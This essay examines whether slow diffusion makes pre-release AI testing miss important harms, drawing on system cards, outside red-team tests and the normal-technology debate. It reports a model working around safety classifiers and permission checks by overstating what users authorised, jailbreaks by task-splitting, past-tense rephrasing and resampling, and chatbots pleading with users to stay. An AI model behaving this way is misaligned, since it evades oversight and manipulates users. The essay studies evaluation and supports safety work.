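# Does slow diffusion mean that pre-release testing of AI misses the harms that matter?

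## What the claim says and the terms it uses

General-purpose AI means AI models and products that can do many different tasks, such as chatbots and the agents that write code or operate a computer for their users. The companies that develop these models and the governments that test them do most of their safety testing before release. Some researchers think these tests miss the harms that matter, because those harms arise only later, as people and organisations slowly build AI into what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, give the best-known version of the underlying idea, that AI's risks arise when people deploy it and not when companies develop it.

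Two harms illustrate the difference. The first is a chatbot helping somebody do something dangerous. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tests for this by sending a new model requests that break its usage policy, in sixteen policy areas and seven languages, and counting the responses that don't help with the harm. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, 99.53% of the responses on claude.ai, the company's consumer service, were harmless. Anthropic had this figure when it released the model.

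For the other harm, suppose that an accounting firm gives the same model to its trainees. The model drafts their reconciliations, the accounts stay correct and the work goes faster. Four years later the seniors who learned the trade by hand have retired, and nobody left at the firm can tell when the model has made a mistake. No single answer in those four years did any damage. Nor could a tester in August 2026 have found the loss by putting a cleverer prompt to the model, because the loss is in the trainees. (Whether AI use really erodes skill like this is an empirical matter. The example only fixes the kind of harm that the claim is about.)

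### Release, adoption, integration, diffusion

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes its definition of general-purpose AI from the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*: systems that learn patterns from large amounts of data and can therefore do a variety of tasks. Most current examples run on large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text. Their generality makes them harder to test. Under risk management standards, an organisation starts by writing down what its system is for, but a chatbot has too many uses for its developer to describe briefly. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a system can do also varies with the prompt, the tools connected to it and the other software around it.

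*Release* is the moment when a model or product becomes available to people outside the developer, though access may not be open to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces two products, released on 9 November, that share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, but organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A developer's own use of a model, often before release, is called *internal use*, so "before release" does not mean "before use". The same announcement reports that, during testing, the new model helped Anthropic's engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

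The next three terms describe what happens outside the developer, and writers on AI often treat them as the same thing. *Adoption* is a person's or organisation's decision to start using a technology. *Integration* means building the technology into an organisation's processes so that its work depends on it. *Diffusion* is the spread of the technology through a society, including the changes in work, rules and habits that deep use requires. A hospital that buys chatbot licences has adopted AI. If it later rewrites its procedures so that every referral letter has to go through the system, it has integrated AI. Diffusion has gone far once most hospitals have done the same, medical schools have changed what they teach and insurers have changed what they pay for. Surveys of whether organisations use AI measure adoption, which can be almost universal when integration has hardly begun.

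Diffusion is also the spread of a whole technology, while a pre-release test covers only one model. Within ten weeks in 2026, Anthropic published cards for Fable 5.1 (1 September) and Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September) and released Fable 5.2 (9 November). The trainees in the example would have worked with many models over four years, and no single release date would mark the start of their loss.

### Three clocks

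People arguing about slow diffusion often treat three different times as one: when use becomes wide and deep, when a harm first occurs, and when someone establishes by evidence that it has occurred. The *diffusion lag* is the time from release to wide and deep use. The *recognition lag* is the time from a harm's first occurrence to its recognition.

The table compares two hypothetical harms. In one, trainees lose a skill. In the other, a chatbot states a wrong dose for a common medicine from its first week on the market, but nobody connects the injuries to it for years.

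| Time after release | Trainees lose a skill | Chatbot states a wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Harm first occurs | Year 3 | Week 1 |
| Use is wide and deep | Year 6 | Year 6 |
| Evidence establishes the harm | Year 8 | Year 8 |
| Recognition lag | 5 years | 8 years |

One of the two stories supports the claim and the other counts against it. They would look alike to a newspaper reader in year 8, because both harms came to light long after release, when AI was already everywhere. But the wrong dose counts against the claim, because the error was present before release and a tester who had asked about that medicine would have found it. A list of harms that the public learned about late is therefore weak evidence for the claim until someone has worked out when each harm began.

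In the skill column, the first trainees lose their skill in year 3, well before use is wide and deep across society, because their firm integrated AI early. Some harms need deep use but not complete diffusion. They appear first among early adopters, where an observer could in principle catch them while most organisations are still deciding what to do.

### What developers test before release in 2026

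Pre-release testing covers all the checks that anyone makes before release: benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks), attempts to provoke bad behaviour, tests for dangerous capabilities and trials by outside evaluators. Developers report the results in a system card. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again one model with two levels of safeguards, is a good example because it is recent and very detailed. It covers seven areas: catastrophic risks under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, cybersecurity, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model works as an agent, alignment (roughly, whether the model pursues aims that its developer and users would accept), the model's welfare, and general capabilities. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house.

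Some of these tests are used to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It therefore decided to keep the biological safeguards it had applied to the previous model.

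Other tests produce a rate. The 99.53% rate of harmless responses came from claude.ai, where the product adds standing instructions to every conversation. When Anthropic sent requests to the bare model, as an outside software developer might, the rate was 94.67%. The share of harmful responses was therefore about eleven times as high on the bare model, before any customer had used it. The grading was deliberately strict, and many of the responses that failed discouraged drug use but gave too much procedural detail. Even so, the rate depends on the setting as well as the model.

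A single question and answer is also very different from real use, and some of Anthropic's tests come closer. Its policy experts describe a persona's aims and tactics, a second Claude model plays that persona over a long conversation, and a grader checks whether the tested model behaved well throughout. The topics include suicide and self-harm, child safety and covert influence campaigns. In a separate test, a version of the model without safety training planned and ran a simulated influence campaign, and it scored in the range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the campaign's targets were simulated people.

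Outside testers also make persistent attempts to misuse a model. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get working cyberattacks out of Fable 5.1, and never succeeded with that model alone. In four sessions, its testers produced a working exploit by splitting the job into innocent-looking requests and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well on their own.

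The card also describes how Anthropic monitored its staff's use of the model for real work. In rare cases, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and a few still rarer lapses made up less than 0.01% of the monitored responses. This evidence comes from actual use before release, though the users were employees of an AI company.

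Other system cards cover similar topics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model held up better than its predecessor in conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about tracking and surveillance. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement, safeguards and the company's internal use of the model.

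Testing of this kind can change the product. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment of the risk that OpenAI's flagship model could be misused in biology. SecureBio got access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and submitted a final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio first got access. With the separate filtering software switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. With the full safeguards on, the model had refused throughout.

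Few of these tests involve people at work with the model, and those that do are short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from a trial in which teams that included experts used Mythos 5.2 on two demanding scientific scenarios. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Sixteen hours is a substantial trial by the field's standards, but the accounting trainees needed four years. No chapter of the Fable 5.1 card covers how months of use affect people or organisations.

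### The claim as an argument

The claim consists of three premises and a conclusion. (1) AI causes harm only when it is used. (2) Deep use comes slowly, because organisations must change their procedures, skills and rules before their work can depend on a new technology. (3) Tests before release cannot reproduce deep use, because the new procedures and rules, and the workers who depend on the technology, do not yet exist. The conclusion is that tests before release miss the harms that matter.

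Safety engineers outside AI would find the third premise familiar. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) contrast "upstream" testing of a model's general abilities with the "downstream" practice of older industries, which assess a product in the place where people will use it. They give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, the danger is contact with frail residents who move unpredictably, so engineers limit the robot's force. In a factory, the people at risk are maintenance staff, who need a reliable way to switch off its autonomy before they approach. Engineers therefore need to know where the robot will be used to judge which control matters more. McDermid and colleagues add that even a car part is hard to analyse apart from its use, because its possible uses vary so much. This problem is greater for a general-purpose model, which has far more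 possible uses.

The argument has two gaps. First, its premise is about use, but its conclusion requires *deep* use. Somebody can ask a chatbot once for help with a weapon without any organisation first changing its procedures. The claim therefore also assumes that the harms that matter come mainly from dependence and changed habits, not from isolated acts. Second, the argument assumes that a test has to reproduce a harm to predict it. SecureBio did not need a real attacker to learn that a refusal was missing. Similarly, if some quality of a model that testers can measure in a week reliably predicted how years of use would affect its users, a test could warn of the harm without recreating those years. Whether such qualities exist is an empirical question, and the claim requires that they do not.

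### Which harms matter

The claim also depends heavily on what "matter" means. The harms that matter could be the most numerous, the most damaging or the least reversible, and these may not be the same harms. A wrong answer that wastes an hour may occur millions of times a day with no lasting effect, whereas a pathogen made with a model's help might escape only once, and its release could not be undone.

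Cost is the hardest of the three to judge from experience. Suppose AI costs each of 100 million users $100 a year in errors and wasted effort, or $10 billion a year in total. Suppose also that each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected loss from the catastrophe is also $10 billion a year, but in most decades the record of harms would show only the errors and wasted effort. Ranking harms by past losses would therefore usually put slow, everyday harms first, whether or not their expected loss is larger.

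Developers have in effect already chosen which harms matter most. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy deals with catastrophic risks, and OpenAI most closely tracks biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement capabilities. This focus makes sense if the priority is preventing irreversible harms, but it is a poor guide to the most common ones. The claim could therefore be true of everyday harms without being true of catastrophes.

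However, the speed of a harm does not reliably show whether it can be undone. The accounting firm's loss of skill becomes harder to reverse as diffusion proceeds. The firm can recover while other firms still train people by hand, because it can hire from them. Once nearly every firm has made the same change, there is nobody to hire, and the profession has to work out again how to teach the skill.

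## The argument that harm follows use, and the objections to it

Most of the material for the three premises comes from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, though they draw a milder conclusion. Their main statement is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" for technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to transform the economy too, over decades. They reject the idea of AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent and escape human control. They present this as a worldview and a "median outcome", without attaching probabilities.

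### Four stages, each with a speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new method to a changed society into four stages. *Invention* is developing new methods, such as large language models, and *innovation* is making products that people can use. Adoption and diffusion follow. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives an example from law: the next version of a language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion comes when law firms take up the tool in large numbers. The table adds to this example the measures and obstacles from Narayanan's World Bank slides, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

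| Stage | Example from law | How researchers measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | A new language model | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into popular ideas |
| Innovation | A research tool that runs on the model | Uplift studies, which compare people's work with and without a product | Products must be reliable, which takes more than a capable model |
| Adoption | A lawyer starts using the tool | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes are costly |
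| Diffusion | Firms reorganise their work and courts change their rules | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

The later stages also hold back the earlier ones. Narayanan thinks AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, so it can improve only as fast as people let it do things. With self-driving cars, for example, each round of driving produced data for the next, but developers could not safely put many more cars on the road until the previous round had gone well, and the process took decades.

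Safety slows adoption most where errors do most damage. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, quotes the essay's passage on this in order to dispute it. Narayanan and Kapoor had collected about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still used decades-old statistical techniques. They attribute much of this to safety, and cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its maker's tests but did far worse on real wards.

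Diffusion itself is even slower, because it needs many people to change together. Factories, for example, had to be reorganised around electric power before they gained much from it. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay.

### Harm needs use, but use can come before release

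The first premise is that AI causes harm only when somebody uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly write that benefits and risks are "realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". They call this a very weak claim, almost a tautology. They infer from it that people and institutions have many chances to shape what happens, and can worry less about how fast capabilities grow.

That claim does not imply that harm comes late, because a developer can deploy a model to millions of people on the day of release. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves complain in the same guide that people confuse deployment with diffusion.

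Deployment does not have to wait for release either. The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within a few years. The group replies that the adopters that matter most are the AI laboratories themselves. It expects *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster. This can happen without hospitals or law firms changing their habits. The laboratories are lightly regulated, and their staff are very good at using AI and already work with their own latest models, so the obstacles in the last two rows of the table hardly apply to them.

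If a model in such a laboratory starts to pursue its own aims while helping to build its successor, the harm still comes from use. The first premise therefore holds, but only if "use" includes use by the developer. The conclusion about testing is then harder to defend, because a check before *internal* use would be the best chance of catching the problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the real bottlenecks lie outside the laboratory, and that an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. In September 2025 they said this held even for self-improving AI, but conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved it. Narayanan (2026) gave this exception more prominence in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul. He called the framework correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity",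 and named recursive self-improvement as its possible cause.

Narayanan, however, did not expect much to follow from the milestone itself. In the keynote he separated four things that people often confuse: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He said that none of them implies any of the others. Self-improvement could mean only that a model proposes small changes to its own design, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work, which researchers have done in some form for years. It could also mean replacing all the world's AI researchers. Even a superintelligent system could not cure cancer from inside a laboratory, because clinical trials often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years.

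The example of clinical trials is good evidence about benefits but much weaker evidence about harms, because a company needs a regulator's permission to sell a drug, while thieves and saboteurs act without permission. Attackers do face some external limits, such as the difficulty of growing a pathogen without infecting themselves. But many of the obstacles on Narayanan's list (regulation, professional liability, the caution of hospital managers) slow down only people who follow the rules. One could accept his account of how slowly AI will enrich the economy and still think that some of its worst harms could come fast. The AI Futures Project goes further and expects that a laboratory with superintelligence could use it to get regulations relaxed.

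How much the exception matters depends on how soon self-improvement might come. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected it to start within 2 to 10 years. The project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026 reports unanimous agreement among its forecasters that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

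On the same day, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a non-profit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). Its founders still hold that human and organisational change limits the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities does. But they say the world needs evidence on the prospects of recursive self-improvement as well as on the pace of diffusion. They also want society's ability to absorb shocks to become central to managing AI's risks, with alignment as only one part of the defence. They criticise "technological determinism", the view that superintelligence will remove every downstream obstacle. The two camps now agree that self-improvement deserves serious study, but disagree about how far it could bypass obstacles in the outside world.

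### People who do not wait for their employers

The second premise is that deep use comes slowly because organisations must change first. The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor in the 2010s had to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion from a chatbot only has to type in the treatment plan. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in one year. It also cites X as a company that safety concerns did not slow down. In 2025 X put an untested update of its chatbot, Grok, into service, and Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler".

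Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures show how many people use AI but not what they do with it. An American Medical Association survey also found that most doctors used AI, but the uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point in the original essay about a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. That use amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

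The AI Futures Project doesn't accept hours of use as the measure. It points to reports, which the US government denied, that officials took the formula for the 2025 tariffs from a chatbot. If they did, a single chatbot session would have been enough to affect world trade.

These surveys are old, and their two figures for doctors are so far apart that the surveys must have measured different things. But the dispute matters for testing whichever figure is closer to the truth. A chatbot can mislead a doctor who asks it to check a treatment plan on the first day, and a tester can give the same chatbot the same plan before release. The more of AI's influence comes through short private sessions like this one, the more of its harm a test could catch.

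Individuals also form habits. A doctor who has checked every plan with a chatbot for two years may no longer look for errors without it, even though the hospital never decided to adopt the chatbot and does not know the doctor uses it. This is the same problem the accounting firm had, but it arises from one person's use. Individual adoption therefore weakens the premise that organisations must change before deep use can begin, but it does not show that deep use is quick, because a habit like the doctor's can still take years to form.

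### Friction or missing ability

A more radical objection is that AI's impact has been slow so far because today's systems lack abilities that human workers have, not because of friction. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is among those who hold this view. Companies regularly take on new employees without reorganising, and a good recruit learns the local systems and unwritten rules and is useful within months. If AI could do the same, the argument goes, it would spread quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes this position as the belief that highly capable systems could adapt to an organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems.

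The two explanations make much the same predictions about the past. As the review notes, the history of electricity would lead us to expect weak productivity figures even if AI turns out to be transformative, so those figures are not evidence that it won't be. But people who expect rapid diffusion can dismiss the same figures as uninformative about systems that do not exist yet. Distinguishing friction from missing ability requires more specific evidence.

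Narayanan provides some of the best evidence for missing ability. People who deploy AI agents name reliability as their main concern, so his team measured it separately from accuracy. An agent that is right on 70% of tasks might always succeed on the same 70%, and a company could safely use it for those. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, which would make it nearly useless for unattended work. The team found that agent benchmarks gave both the same score. It then examined models from three leading companies, released over roughly two years, for consistency, robustness to small changes, ability to recognize their own mistakes and the severity of their failures. Narayanan reports that accuracy rose sharply over that period, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

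Narayanan lists reliability among the barriers that "are not things that will be solved in the lab", along with regulation, integration with existing systems and the tacit knowledge of professions. But reliability, unlike the others, depends largely on the AI system itself. If a developer released a much more reliable agent, customers would notice the difference without having to reorganise first. To that extent, the impact of AI agents was slow because the agents were not capable enough.

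But there is also evidence that people can be slow to use an ability they already have. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT began offering "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Usage jumped when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose a thinking model automatically when it seemed useful. That product change removed much of the friction within weeks, so the example is a poor guide to how long courts or hospitals will take to adopt AI.

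Software engineering shows how hard it is to keep the two explanations apart. Narayanan divides the job into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering something that one can answer for. The middle part was perhaps a third of the work. If AI reduced it to nothing, the other two-thirds would remain, and an engineer would get through 1.5 times as much work as before:

1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 1.5

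Narayanan argues that extremely fast coding has not made engineers ten times as productive because their job also includes working out what a customer needs and maintaining a large system. However, those are abilities too, and a critic can say that AI has so far learned a third of the job and will learn more. The next model may be able to do the work that limits the usefulness of today's. The exception would be an obstacle that no ability can remove, such as a law that requires a human signature.

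A better test would be to track use of a model that doesn't change. Narayanan predicts that AI would keep transforming the economy for decades even if models stopped improving, because people would gradually remove the obstacles to adoption. If adoption is instead limited mainly by what models can't do, use of an unchanged model should level off fairly soon, and each more capable model should spread faster than the last, including among organisations that have changed nothing. Developers replace their models too often for anyone to have run this test cleanly.

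If the critics are right and a more capable model ends the lag, the second premise would be false, but pre-release tests would be no better at reproducing years of use. Millions of people and firms would come to depend on a model soon after its release, before anyone had watched early adopters for long. The tests could miss just as much, and there would be less time to correct the mistake. Slow diffusion is a reason to doubt pre-release tests, but it also gives society time to find the harms they miss.

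### An ordinary email

The third premise is that tests before release cannot reproduce the conditions that make AI harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give an argument for it that does not depend on time. A criminal asks a chatbot for an email telling an employee that a project deadline is close and that the details are behind a link. Thousands of honest managers send the same email every week. The page behind the link makes this one a phishing attack. The chatbot never sees that page, so its developer could stop it from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

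They think the same holds for much other misuse. A propagandist can have a chatbot summarise true news stories accurately and then add the misleading context by hand. In one study of vaccine hesitancy, true but misleading posts on social media had about 50 times the effect of false ones. Someone who wants to make a pathogen would mostly ask questions about ordinary biology, so a model that could never help them would have to refuse all bioengineering requests.

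In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor played down the alarm about biological weapons, partly because the information was already on the internet and the hard steps were practical ones. That argument is harder to defend now that Anthropic has tentatively concluded that Fable 5.1 could help with a known weapon. But the point about context still holds, because many of the questions someone would ask while making a weapon would look innocent on their own.

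In a short reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024), who works on law and AI, agrees with much of the argument but objects to the blanket statement. O'Keefe argues that some safety measures make sense inside the model and others in the product around it or the place where people use it, and that deciding which belongs where takes skill.

The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions from the start, such as that a model should refuse to make sexual images of children, because these are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They write mainly about misuse, and say the argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They think it makes sense to study the model when the concern is that people rely too much on flawed legal or medical advice. They also want testers to find out what attackers can newly do, so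 that others can prepare, and to stop asking whether someone can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. They would rather have outsiders do this testing, since a developer that discovers a danger it cannot fix has to admit that it is releasing the model anyway.

Later tests have supported both positions. OpenAI could fix the missing refusals that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra by changing the model, as O'Keefe would expect. But in the exploit that Trajectory Labs pieced together with Fable 5.1 and a weaker model, each request to Fable looked innocent, which is the same problem as with the phishing email. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested a defence that fits this problem. Someone who reviews hundreds of requests from one account afterwards has far more evidence than a model judging them one by one.

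### Late harms and hidden harms

The phishing email also counts against the claim that pre-release tests miss harms because diffusion is slow. It can do damage in the first week after a model's release, without any change in people's habits, and a test of the model would still miss it. Whether a harm arrives late is separate from whether testers can detect it, and all four combinations occur.

| | A check of the model could give warning | No check of the model could give warning |
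|---|---|---|
| **Harm comes soon after release** | A chatbot gives voters wrong information about an election | A criminal uses a chatbot's ordinary email for phishing |
| **Harm comes after long or wide use** | People grow dependent on a companion chatbot that pleads with them to stay | Most litigants use AI, and sound but needless filings overwhelm the courts |

The election example comes from an investigation by the AI Democracy Projects, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite. The investigation asked several models questions about an election and found that most gave wrong answers at high rates. Anyone could have asked those questions before the models were released.

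Dependence on a chatbot takes months to develop, but testers can look for warning signs sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that people, including themselves, had widely discussed chatbot addiction in advance, mostly by analogy with social media. Following that analogy, a tester can say goodbye to a companion chatbot a thousand times and count how often it tries to keep the conversation going. The count would not show how many users will come to harm, but a high count would be a reason to change the product before release.

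In the courts, by contrast, every filing might be accurate and well argued, so a tester who read them all would find nothing wrong with the model. The harm comes from the number of filings and how opponents respond. Narayanan says AI has already made it much easier to file lawsuits, though he mentions this mainly as good news for lawyers' employment. Someone might well foresee the overload by studying courts, but not by testing the model. The claim about slow diffusion is right for harms of this kind, but the argument holds only if they make up most of the harms that matter.

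Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the social effects of a technology emerge from its interaction with people and are hard to deduce from the technology alone. They give the example of a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, predicted the next five years of AI. The essay got the technology strikingly right but did much worse on the social effects, as Kokotajlo has conceded. Many people expected AI to be used to manipulate elections on a large scale, but as of September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought this had not happened. Hardly anyone expected "AI psychosis", in which people develop delusions during long exchanges with a flattering chatbot. They add that foreseeing that chatbots might affect mental health is different from predicting which effects will appear and how to avoid them.

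These few cases were chosen by people with a thesis to defend. They show that forecasters do badly, but that doesn't quite show that tests do. A tester can measure a model's flattery in an afternoon, but testers had no reason to treat it as dangerous until the first cases of harm. After that, they could check the next model for it before release. A late harm is therefore most likely to escape testing the first time it happens. Whether testers catch it in later models depends on whether its cause is the model's behaviour, as with flattery, or something outside the model, such as the number of lawsuits.

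## What a test before release can and cannot detect

Tests before release often give a poor idea of how a model will behave in use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call this the "evaluation gap" and describe three limits of current tests. First, many benchmarks measure the intended ability poorly, partly because a model can find shortcuts through multiple-choice questions. Second, a model can score well and still behave badly. In one study, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Third, testers can't think of every way a model might fail. Some models that refuse a harmful request have answered it once the user rephrased it in the past tense.

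The researchers who studied warm models found the errors by experiment, and a developer could run the same experiment before release. Bengio and colleagues take the study as a sign that some harms surface only after release, but the benchmarks were the wrong test. The claim about slow diffusion holds only if even a well-chosen test would miss some harms. Such a test could miss a harm for four reasons: the failure may be too rare to turn up, the harm may need long exposure, it may depend on the organisation around the system, or it may appear only when most of a society uses the system.

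| Why the test misses the harm | Hypothetical example | What a tester would need | Does it depend on diffusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity | One answer in a million gives a dangerous dose | More conversations | No |
| Exposure | Users lose a skill over several years | The same users, years later | Yes, on how long and how heavily people use the system |
| Organisation | Hospital staff stop checking the system's letters | A hospital that has rebuilt its work around the system | Yes, on integration |
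| Society | Every bank turns down the same applicants | A market in which most banks use the system | Yes, on how many organisations use it |

### Rare failures

Suppose that a tester runs a model through 10,000 conversations, a random sample of the kind that users will have, and finds no failure. The true failure rate, p, may still be above zero, because n conversations will all be clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

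(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A system that passes 10,000 test conversations without a failure could still have a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. In a service with a billion conversations a day, that rate would mean 300,000 failures a day.

A failure that happens once in a million conversations would probably not turn up in this test at all. The chance of seeing it is only 1%:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

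At a billion conversations a day, however, it would happen about 1,000 times daily. That volume is realistic, since Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people send language models billions of queries every day.

This kind of failure can occur without slow diffusion. If a company puts a new model into a chatbot that already has a billion conversations a day, a one-in-a-million failure will occur about every minute and a half from the start. It can affect a first-time visitor as easily as somebody who has relied on the chatbot for years. More testing would also help, since a tester who ran three million random conversations would have a 95% chance of seeing such a failure at least once.

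The 3/n bound holds only if the test conversations are a fair sample of real ones, and many tests deliberately use unrepresentative ones. OpenAI built one set of prompts around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warned in the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that the resulting error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Testing on hard prompts reveals failures faster, but it doesn't measure how often users will encounter them.

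Testers can also miss a failure by asking only once, since a model's answers vary at random. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When they took one answer to each request, with the model choosing the most likely word at every step, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. None of the requests used a jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safety training, so a user could have got the same answers by pressing "try again" enough times.

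### Harms that need long exposure

Other harms don't occur in any one conversation. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of affectionate language from a chatbot. One affectionate reply may do no harm, so a tester who reads replies one at a time has nothing to mark as a failure. Hundreds of them may make a lonely person dependent, though this varies greatly from person to person.

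The alternative is to follow people and count what happens to them. How many people this takes depends on how common the harm is already. Let r be the known background rate of some illness and D the amount by which a product raises it. In N person-years (one person using the product for one year is one person-year) there would be about rN cases anyway, and chance alone moves that number up or down by about √(rN). For an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, the extra cases must be about 2.8 times as large as this chance variation:

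DN = 2.8√(rN), which gives N ≈ 7.84 r/D²

If an illness has 14 cases per 100,000 people a year and chatbot use raises that rate by 10%, researchers would need about 5.6 million person-years of data to detect the increase. Over that many person-years, they would expect 784 cases without chatbot use and 78 more with it.

No developer will run a trial of that size before release. A trial in which a thousand people use a model for four weeks would cover 77 person-years, in which researchers would expect about a hundredth of a case. It would almost certainly find no cases, just as drug trials can miss rare side effects. But it would be about large enough to detect a doubling of something that happens to 10% of people each year, if the effect appears within four weeks. Trials before release can therefore look for effects that are large, common and quick.

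After release, a billion users supply 5.6 million person-years in about two days, so researchers studying a product that popular no longer need to wait for it to spread further. But they can use this data only if they know both who used the chatbot and who fell ill. Hospitals have the diagnoses, and Akpinar and colleagues point out that developers' logs don't record what happens to users. If researchers could link the two kinds of record for 10 million users, they would reach 5.6 million person-years in about seven months. With 10,000 volunteers, they would need 560 years. The delay in this case comes from measurement, and it could continue long after diffusion was complete.

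The formula also overstates how well a test can detect harm, in two ways. It treats all person-years as equal, but a harm that takes three years to develop won't appear among people who started last month, however many of them there are. And it assumes the background rate is known. If people who are already unwell turn to chatbots more often, users will have more illness than non-users even if chatbots are harmless, and a larger sample won't correct this.

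Choosing the right people to study can save far more time than adding users. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that developers test their systems as if every user were a typical adult, and so overlook children, adolescents and older people. Suppose one user in ten is an adolescent, all users have the same background rate, and a chatbot doubles that rate among adolescents but does not affect anyone else. The rate across all users then rises by 10%. By the formula, detecting that rise would take 5.6 million person-years, whereas a study of adolescents alone would need 56,000.

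Williams and Scurrell call harms that build up over months "undetectable in principle via static pre-release content rubrics", meaning fixed checklists for judging what a model writes. Such a checklist can't detect the harm itself, but it could cover warning signs, such as a companion chatbot pleading with a user to stay. They also say that one harm on their list, the loss of skills that people are still learning, is so far a hypothesis for researchers to test.

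### Harms that depend on organisations or whole societies

An organisation can make a model more dangerous without changing the model. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to draft every referral letter, and one draft in 200 leaves out an allergy. At first a clerk reads the drafts carefully and catches 95% of these omissions, so one letter in 4,000 goes out with the mistake. Because the drafts are so good, the hospital gives the clerk far more of them to read. The clerk now catches only half of the omissions, so one letter in 400 goes out with the mistake. The risk to patients has risen tenfold, even though the model leaves out allergies as often as before.

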